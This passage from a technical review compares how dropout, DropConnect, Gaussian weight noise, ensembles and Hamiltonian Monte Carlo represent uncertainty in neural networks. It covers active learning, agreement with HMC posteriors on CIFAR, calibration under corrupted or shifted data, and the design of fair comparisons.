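Foong and colleagues tested the practical effect with active learning on the naval propulsion data, which have 14 input variables and 11,934 examples. They gave each model five random labelled examples, then added 50 more one at a time, always choosing the example with the highest predictive variance. The table compares the final test error with the error from randomly chosen examples. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

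| Method | 1 hidden layer, chosen | 1 hidden layer, random | 3 hidden layers, chosen | 3 hidden layers, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, infinitely wide network | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Independent Gaussian weights | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

Choosing examples by their uncertainty cut the error to about a third with exact inference, but tripled it with dropout in a network with one hidden layer. The examples form clusters at different distances from the origin, and the Gaussian-weight network never picked any from many of the inner clusters, as one would expect from the theorem.

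Dropout failed differently, by repeatedly returning to clusters it had already sampled heavily, because its uncertainty there didn't go down. This behavior illustrates Osband's objection on a real dataset. The three-layer dropout network still benefited slightly from choosing its own examples. Foong and colleagues had picked this dataset because they had seen active learning fail on it, so the results don't show how often the problem occurs. Dropout has helped active learning on other data, such as handwritten digits.

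### Sampling the posterior of an image classifier

All of these tests use small networks or low-dimensional data. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) ran HMC on a 20-layer residual network. HMC treats the posterior as a landscape in which more probable weights lie lower. It gives an imaginary particle a random push, simulates its path in small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that makes the samples follow the posterior in the long run. Each step requires the gradient over the entire training set.

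For CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues used 70,248 steps per sample. They ran three independent chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept 240 from each, giving 720 networks. This took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data, spread over 512 specialised processors.

They had to change the network and its training to get a well-defined posterior. Batch normalisation makes the output for each image depend on the other images in its batch, so they replaced it with a form of normalisation that treats every image separately. They also left out data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of training images, because it has no clear interpretation as a likelihood. Many everyday image classifiers use both batch normalisation and data augmentation, so it is unclear what posterior an approximation should match for them.

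HMC had better accuracy and log-likelihood on ordinary test images than a single trained network, an ensemble of 50 networks or a network with independent Gaussian weights. The ensemble's predictions were closer to HMC's than the Gaussian network's. This casts some doubt on the idea that noise around one solution makes a network Bayesian, because the members of an ordinary ensemble have no weight noise and differ only in the solutions that training reached. The HMC samples' predictions differed greatly on some images, with one network giving the true label a probability near 1 and another near 0.

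Their main comparisons did not include dropout or any other activation noise. But they released the samples, so other researchers can use them as a reference.

### Dropout ensembles against HMC

Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022), in *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, compared an ensemble of dropout networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). They trained 50 networks with the same architecture, each with dropout, and made predictions with one random pass through each. The baseline was an ordinary ensemble of 50 networks. They measured each ensemble's agreement with HMC, which is the share of test images on which the two choose the same class.

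| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Agreement with HMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | HMC | 90.7% | 0.307 | 0.059 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary ensemble | 88.8% | 0.339 | 0.028 | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout ensemble | 90.8% | 0.301 | 0.057 | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | HMC | 67.4% | 1.205 | 0.131 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary ensemble | 62.8% | 1.477 | 0.157 | 71.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Dropout ensemble | 68.5% | 1.167 | 0.124 | 77.2% |

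The dropout ensemble was closer to HMC on every measure, including the predicted probabilities and the distribution of their entropies. This is the best direct evidence that activation noise can bring predictions closer to those of a near-exact posterior on a realistic task.

These results are evidence about ensembles, though, because each of 50 separately trained networks contributes a single mask. This loses the main advantage of Monte Carlo dropout, which is that one network is enough, and the results don't show how close one dropout network would come on its own.

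The comparison also favours dropout because Balabanov and colleagues tuned the dropout rates to approach the HMC results, which is possible only when those results are already available. An ordinary ensemble has no dropout rate to tune. They tried to give another baseline, an ensemble with averaged weights, a similar chance by reporting the version that came closest to HMC.

Which kind of noise works best depends on the task. On CIFAR, dropout did better than both DropConnect and a new design in which each unit switches at random between two trained sets of incoming weights. The order changed on a toy problem, where small networks with two layers of ten units separated two classes of points in a plane. Ensembles of 1,024 networks were compared with 8,000 HMC samples. Dropout and DropConnect ensembles were further from HMC than the ordinary ensemble was, while the switching design was slightly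 closer. Balabanov and colleagues noticed that the training loss fluctuated strongly for the two worse methods. This may be because removing one unit out of ten is a large disturbance.

### Better scores, worse match

The CIFAR-10 results show that a calibration score can rank approximations badly. The ordinary ensemble's ECE was less than half of HMC's, so choosing between the two ensembles by ECE would have favored the one further from the posterior. The dropout ensemble also had slightly better accuracy and NLL than HMC. A perfect approximation would have matched HMC's scores, so better inference can't explain any improvement beyond them.

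Yao and colleagues had found the same problem in small regression networks, where an overconfident approximation scored higher than HMC on test log-likelihood. The CIFAR experiments use a less exact reference posterior, but they show the problem on standard benchmarks for comparing methods.

The conflict between accuracy and closeness to the posterior is larger on corrupted images. Averaged over 16 kinds of corruption applied to the CIFAR-10 test images, accuracy was 71.1% for HMC, 76.3% for the dropout ensemble and 78.5% for the ordinary ensemble. The dropout ensemble had the higher agreement with HMC, at 83.1% compared with 79.8% for the ordinary ensemble. Izmailov and colleagues had already found that even a single ordinary network can beat HMC on heavily corrupted images.

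Detection of unfamiliar images is also an unreliable measure of Bayesian accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on images of house numbers, and measured an AUROC of 0.881 for HMC and 0.853 for an ensemble. A specialised detector that does not try to approximate a posterior reached 0.991. The high AUROCs of Gaussian-process activations and activation switching may be useful in practice, but they are very little evidence that either method resembles Bayesian inference.

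### How exact the reference is

HMC is guaranteed to be correct only if it runs forever, so Izmailov and colleagues checked their three chains by comparing the variance within each chain to the variance across all of them, for both predictions and weights. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, the two variances were close enough to pass a common test of convergence. For some of the weights they were far apart, so the chains had settled in different regions of weight space, even though their predictions were mostly similar.

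Sharma and colleagues reanalyzed the same samples. All three chains chose the same class for about 90% of the ordinary test images, but for less than 60% under some types of corruption. To test whether the limited number of samples could explain this, they repeatedly resampled one chain. The resampled chains agreed with each other on more than 94% of the images in every condition, so the disagreement comes from differences between the original chains. Each chain has explored only part of the range of predictions under the posterior, and a fourth would probably add something new.

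This limits what the comparison with dropout ensembles can establish. If all three chains agree on 90% of the images, then two chains picked at random agree on at most about 93%. The ensembles agree with the average over all three chains on 92.5% and 94.1% of images. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the 93%, but they are high enough for errors in the reference to matter. The larger gap on CIFAR-100 is more convincing. On corrupted images, where the chains differ most, the percentages measure agreement with three incomplete samples of the posterior.

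### Making only some weights random

Even 60 million passes through the data may not produce a reliable posterior over all the weights, so Sharma and colleagues tested whether all the weights need to be random. They also used HMC, on a one-dimensional problem with about 50 data points. They first trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers, then sampled only the first layer's weights and left the others fixed. The predictions had nearly the same uncertainty between clusters as when they sampled every weight, and the procedure was about seven times faster.

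On standard regression datasets, one study sampled only the weights with the largest trained values and gradually increased how many it sampled. Performance on random test splits improved at first and then levelled off. When the test examples came from a gap in the middle of the data, performance improved and then got worse, so the fully random network was not the best under accurate inference.

Restricting the noise to fewer weights can also fix a poor approximation. With about 1,000 data points and independent Gaussians, a network with noise on every weight had too little uncertainty in the gap. A network with noise only on the output layer had far more, even with the same kind of approximation and 200 times fewer random weights. This is consistent with Foong and colleagues' theorems, because their limit on how much the variance can rise in the gap applies to networks with one hidden layer,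 and this network had two. With fixed lower layers, the output is a linear model of learned features, for which independent Gaussians may be a more accurate approximation.

For a larger residual network on CIFAR, the results with independent Gaussians were as follows:

| Random weights | NLL, CIFAR-10 | NLL, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.187 | 0.862 |
| All | 0.214 | 0.944 |
| Input layer | 0.187 | 0.861 |
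| Output layer | 0.189 | 0.933 |
| Output layer and last block | 0.168 | 0.834 |

Randomising only the input layer works better than randomising every weight, but no better than an ordinary network with no randomness. Much of the apparent advantage of partly random networks in this table arises because noise on every weight makes performance worse. Only the version with a random last block and output layer clearly improves on the ordinary network. With the Laplace approximation, noise on just the input and output layers worked slightly better than noise on all the weights, with 900 times fewer random parameters.

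The fixed weights in these networks have no uncertainty, so the target is a posterior over the random weights given the values of the others, and it depends on which weights are fixed. Sharma and colleagues don't present the networks as approximations to the full posterior. Networks with learned noise on their units have the same kind of target. A comparison with HMC over all the weights would include the effect of fixing some quantities in the measured error. Running HMC over the same few random quantities, with everything else fixed, would measure the accuracy of the inference itself.

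## Calibration of unit noise and weight noise under changed data

People who use these networks mostly want the predicted probabilities to stay accurate when the data change, such as when images are blurred or recordings come from a different laboratory. Few experiments directly compare unit noise and weight noise under such changes, and most of those also vary something besides the type of noise.

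### Dropping units and dropping weights

McClure and Kriegeskorte (2016), in *Robustly representing uncertainty through sampling in deep neural networks*, trained the same convolutional networks with dropout, which puts noise on the units, and with DropConnect, which gives every weight its own random multiplier. They tried each method with Bernoulli noise and with Gaussian noise of matching variance. Each network had a single drop rate p, tuned on validation images. The table shows test error with the noise switched off and with ten random passes averaged.

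| Noise | CIFAR-10, noise off | CIFAR-10, ten passes | MNIST, ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.86% | – | – |
| Bernoulli, on units | 11.23% | 9.95% | 0.48% |
| Gaussian, on units | 9.07% | 9.00% | 0.36% |
| Bernoulli, on weights | 16.46% | 16.59% | 0.56% |
| Gaussian, on weights | 16.78% | 16.65% | 0.58% |
| Bernoulli on units, Gaussian on weights | 10.64% | 10.05% | 0.46% |

Unit noise (dropout) was far more accurate than weight noise (DropConnect) on clean CIFAR-10 images. This ranking changed as McClure and Kriegeskorte added stronger Gaussian noise to the test images. The dropout networks lost accuracy faster, and the DropConnect networks' probabilities stayed closer to the observed frequencies. Gaussian dropout, the most accurate method on clean images, was less robust to this noise than Bernoulli dropout. Averaging predictions over random passes improved calibration on noisy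 images, even where it did not improve accuracy.

One strength of this experiment is that neither placement learns its noise level from the data, so learned variances can't explain the difference.

Clean accuracy is a serious confound, however. A network with 17% error should be less confident than one with 9% error, and lower confidence helps calibration once the images become hard to read. The networks may also differ in how much noise reaches the output, even at the same p. Suppose a unit with activation 1 feeds 100 linear units through weights of 1, and the output is their average. With p = 0.5 and the usual rescaling, each of the 100 values has variance 1 under both dropout and DropConnect. Dropout zeroes or doubles all the values together, so the output also has variance 1, whereas DropConnect zeroes or doubles each one independently, which reduces the output's variance to 0.01.

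The combined network in the last row is better evidence for weight noise. Its error on clean images is almost the same as Bernoulli dropout's, but it represented uncertainty more robustly on noisy images. However, it has an additional source of noise, so the gain could come from the amount of noise rather than its placement.

### The 2019 benchmark

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, by Ovadia and colleagues, is the best-known comparison under changed data. It covers Monte Carlo dropout, independent Gaussian weights, ensembles of ten networks and temperature scaling. For CIFAR-10, it uses 16 kinds of image corruption at five levels of severity, which gives 80 altered test sets. The table shows the median score over these sets and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the sets exceed.

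| Method | Brier score, median | Brier score, upper quartile | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.425 | 0.747 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.670 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Dropout | 0.349 | 0.633 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Gaussian weights | 0.363 | 0.604 | 0.064 | 0.187 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 0.572 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Dropout has a better median Brier score than Gaussian weights, but Gaussian weights do better at the upper quartile, where the damage is worse. Dropout has the better ECE at both the median and the upper quartile. The ensemble has the best scores overall.

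The same pattern was stronger on handwritten digits. Gaussian weights had the lowest accuracy on the original test images but, as with DropConnect, held up best on changed data. Their Brier score was clearly the best once Ovadia and colleagues had rotated or shifted the digits far enough, and they were also the least confident method under heavy shift.

The networks in the CIFAR-10 comparison differ in more than their noise. Variational inference was hard to train in a residual network, so Ovadia and colleagues put random weights in just one layer of each residual branch, removed batch normalisation and changed the activation function. The dropout network kept its ordinary architecture. Any of these changes could affect how the network responds to a blurred image.

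There was little to compare on larger problems. The ImageNet test used Gaussian weights only in the last layer, which gave a median ECE of 0.106, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 0.102. Dropout lowered ECE to 0.043 but had a worse Brier score than the ordinary network (0.754 against 0.733). In predicting clicks on advertisements, the network with Gaussian weights had a Brier score of 0.512 however much the data changed. About a quarter of the advertisements were clicked, so this is roughly the score of a model that always predicts "no click" with near certainty. The network failed to train properly, so this result is little evidence about weight noise in general.

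Even the benefit of dropout on corrupted CIFAR-10 images depends on the network. Dropout slightly worsened ECE in the wider residual network that Dusenberry and colleagues used.

Architecture can reverse which method is better calibrated on unchanged data too. *On the Validity of Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation* (Mitros and Mac Namee, 2019) compared dropout with SWAG, a form of weight noise, on three image datasets and found similar accuracy. On all three, dropout had lower ECE with VGG16, an older convolutional network (0.042 against 0.050 on CIFAR-10), while SWAG had lower ECE with WideResNet-28x10 (0.010 against 0.026 on CIFAR-10).

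### Comparisons from 2026

In *Beyond Car Sharing*, Lobato, Achir and Viana (2026) forecast how much computing power the vehicles near a mobile base station could lend to other users one second later. They simulated this capacity, measured in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), from the movements of taxis in Beijing, and trained separate models for 45 base stations. They used four days of data for training, the fifth for validation and the sixth for testing. ECE here is the average gap between the stated and actual coverage of the 50%, 80%, 90% and 95% prediction intervals.

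| Method | ECE, percentage points | Coverage of 95% intervals | Width of 95% intervals, TOPS | Median error, TOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian weights | 13.2 | 95.7% | 287 | 36 |
| Dropout | 19.8 | 99.0% | 1,006 | 35 |
| Ensemble | 18.0 | 98.1% | 313 | 20 |

Weight noise was better calibrated than dropout for stable, moderate and volatile base stations. Dropout's forecasts were about as accurate, but its intervals were too wide, at 3.5 times the width of those from weight noise.

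A lower dropout rate or a simple rescaling might therefore have closed much of the gap. Lobato and colleagues used the validation day to fit a temperature for their own network's 95% interval, and it isn't clear whether they corrected the dropout network in the same way. Their network also uses dropout at a rate of 0.1, so its noise isn't only in the weights. Its 95% intervals are accurate, but an average gap of 13.2 points means that the intervals at some other levels are far off. The test data come from a later day, which is a realistic but probably mild change.

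Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, took more care to make the methods comparable. They trained dropout networks, networks with Gaussian weights and ensembles of ten to similar accuracy, and used 100 random passes for the first two. For one task, they trained models to predict which proteins bind to a piece of human RNA, and applied them to eight coronavirus genomes. All three methods usually gave higher uncertainty for the viral sequences than for the human ones, with an AUROC of 0.89 for dropout, 0.87 for Gaussian weights and 0.84 for ensembles. No binding labels exist for these genomes, so the test can't measure calibration.

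The methods differed more clearly on a second task, identifying cell types from gene activity. Saran and colleagues cut the number of training examples of one cell type from 2,673 to 587. The typical standard deviation of predictions of that type became almost 50 times as large with Gaussian weights, roughly doubled with ensembles, and didn't change with dropout. Dropout's predictions were uncertain for every cell, with a median standard deviation between 0.14 and 0.22 on the balanced data, although their accuracy was 98% to 99%.

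The network's small size probably explains much of this. Its hidden layers had ten units each, and the dropout rate was 0.3. If ten units contribute equally to a logit, dropping them at that rate gives the logit a standard deviation of 21% of its mean, regardless of the number of training cells. With 1,000 units, it would be 2%. On the protein task, which used a larger network, dropout responded to class imbalance in the expected direction.

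Training with weight noise was unreliable. On one version of the protein task, accuracy was between 0.92 and 0.95 in four runs and 0.65 in the fifth.

Two other recent papers each test only one of the two kinds of noise. Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, tested nine methods for classifying sleep stages in rodents. The changed data came from other laboratories, mice with a different genotype, and rats. Several of the methods used weight noise, and those that combined independently trained networks did best. Averaging over networks generally improved accuracy and calibration on the changed data, with only modest gains on the original kind of data. They note that recent sleep studies of this sort have mostly relied on dropout, but they did not test it. *Is BatchEnsemble a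 Single Model?* (2026) tests dropout but not weight noise. On CIFAR-10, including heavily corrupted images, dropout improved on a single network but fell short of ensembles.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) states that variational weight noise has consistently done worse than ensembles, and attributes this to approximations that stay near one solution. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) states that networks with this noise often become overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Ovadia and colleagues saw the reverse on handwritten digits, so knowing that a network uses variational weight noise isn't enough to predict how it will behave.

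### Noise during training only

Training with noise also changes the learned weights, so it can affect calibration even when the network predicts without noise. Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Noise*, tested this for many kinds of noise, with 50 tuning trials for each. They chose settings by NLL on clean validation data, trained each final network three times and made predictions with a single noise-free pass. The table shows results on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, on corrupted versions of those photographs, and on black-and-white sketches of the same classes.

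| Noise in training | Error | ECE | ECE, corrupted | ECE, sketches | NLL, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 16.4% | 10.1% | 8.7% | 3.90 |
| Dropout | 43.3% | 10.3% | 20.1% | 34.7% | 3.69 |
| Gaussian, on units | 54.0% | 14.8% | 9.8% | 9.0% | 3.87 |
| DropConnect | 54.3% | 15.5% | 10.1% | 7.8% | 3.90 |
| Gaussian, on weights | 54.2% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 3.89 |

Dropout improved calibration on ordinary photographs but made it much worse on changed ones. The networks with dropout classified only 12% of the sketches correctly, with average confidence as high as 47%. The networks with weight noise stayed better calibrated, as in McClure and Kriegeskorte's experiment.

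But Gaussian noise on the units behaved like the two kinds of weight noise. All three networks scored close to the network without noise in every column, perhaps because tuning left them with very little noise. The results therefore separate dropout from the other methods, rather than unit noise from weight noise. Despite its poor ECE, dropout had the best NLL on corrupted images because it was more accurate.

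The results varied by dataset. On corrupted images of street-view house numbers, dropout cut expected calibration error from 15.6% to 6.6%, while DropConnect cut it only to 14.9%. For regression on tabular data, Gaussian noise on weights, units or inputs was among the most useful kinds of noise when the data was unchanged.

A method's calibration on clean images was a poor guide to its calibration on corrupted ones. Ferianc and colleagues ranked the methods on clean and on corrupted TinyImageNet images, then computed the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.91 when the methods were ranked by error, but only 0.12 when they were ranked by ECE.

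These results depend heavily on tuning. In an earlier version of the study, *Impact of Noise on Calibration and Generalisation of Neural Networks* (Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues, 2023), the ECE on corrupted CIFAR-100 images was 25.8% with dropout and 15.2% without noise. After retuning for the later version, which used the same kind of network and the same dataset, the figures were 8.6% and 7.4%. Dropout's apparent disadvantage shrank from 10.6 to 1.2 percentage points.

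### How settings change the ranking

A simple example shows why the noise level can matter more than its placement. Suppose a network chooses between two classes, and its logit for one of them is 3 on average, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95 without noise. Gaussian noise on the logit pulls the average probability towards one half:

| Standard deviation of the logit | Average probability | Gap if 95% of images belong to that class | Gap if 75% do |
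|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

If corruption lowers accuracy from 95% to 75% without changing the logits, the noisiest network goes from worst calibrated to best. Its confidence was just as low on the clean images, so the improvement doesn't come from detecting the corruption. The table would be the same for unit noise and weight noise. A method that is less accurate or less confident on clean data but better calibrated on corrupted data may therefore just have more noise.

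Calibration also depends on the number of passes. In the last row, if 75% of the images belong to the favoured class, the average over many passes is perfectly calibrated. A single random pass picks the right class only 64% of the time, but its average confidence is about 0.90 because individual logits are often far from zero. If one method is very noisy, comparing it after five passes with another method after a hundred could reverse their order.

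The number of passes needed depends on the measure. Ovadia and colleagues found that the Brier score on CIFAR-10 improved little after about five passes. Lobato and colleagues found that the spread in coverage of 95% intervals at volatile base stations, across stations and repeated trials, fell from 14.3 percentage points with 25 samples to 1.9 with 1,000.

Temperature scaling can provide some of the same benefit as noise. In the example, dividing the noise-free logit by 2.73 also gives a probability of 0.75, without any random numbers. In the 2019 benchmark, an ordinary network with temperature scaling had a lower median ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images than a network with Gaussian weights (0.049 against 0.064), but a worse Brier score. A temperature fitted on clean data stays fixed when the data change, and on the advertising data temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to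 0.113.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Most of the head-to-head studies compare dropout, whose noise level the user sets, with Gaussian weights, whose variances the network learns. They therefore change two things at once. Separating the two effects requires all four combinations:

| | Noise level set by hand | Noise level learned from data |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on units | Dropout | Rank-1 and node-based networks |
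| Noise on weights | DropConnect | Independent Gaussian weights |

McClure and Kriegeskorte compared unit noise with weight noise, both with fixed noise levels. Ovadia, Saran, Lobato and their colleagues compared fixed noise on the units with learned noise on the weights. Gaussian weights responded to the missing cell type and dropout didn't, probably because variational inference had learned a variance for each weight. Learned noise on the units might have responded too.

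All four networks should have the same layers, normalisation, data augmentation and number of tuning trials. Using the same dropout rate p doesn't ensure the same amount of noise, as the 100-unit example showed. It is better to tune each noise level by NLL on the same clean validation set, and also to compare the methods at settings where their predictions vary equally on clean data. Neither step should use the changed data, because that would favour whichever method had more settings to adjust.

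The methods should have similar clean accuracy, which may require training some networks for longer, as Saran and colleagues did with Gaussian weights. Where accuracy can't be matched, one can plot calibration against accuracy for each level of damage, as McClure and Kriegeskorte did. They found that random passes generally improved calibration at a given accuracy. Each method also needs several training runs, since the spread between random passes of one trained network doesn't include failures like the one Saran and colleagues had.

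Every method should use the same number of passes, enough for the scores to settle. A second comparison should give the methods equal computing time, for users who can't run that many passes. Every method should be scored with and without a temperature fitted on the same clean data. If a difference disappears after temperature scaling, it came from the overall level of confidence.

The choice of uncertainty score can also affect the result. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that comparisons usually mix differences in training and accuracy with differences in how a method represents uncertainty. They kept each network's predictions fixed and changed only how they turned those predictions into an uncertainty score. No representation was best under every score, and the differences were clearer in detecting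 unfamiliar inputs than in deciding which predictions to reject.

Measuring calibration on changed data requires labels. The data should also include natural changes, such as a new laboratory, because added pixel noise may resemble the noise used in training. Results should be reported separately for each level of severity, because an average over all 80 corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 would hide that dropout had the better Brier score under mild corruption and Gaussian weights had the better score under severe corruption.
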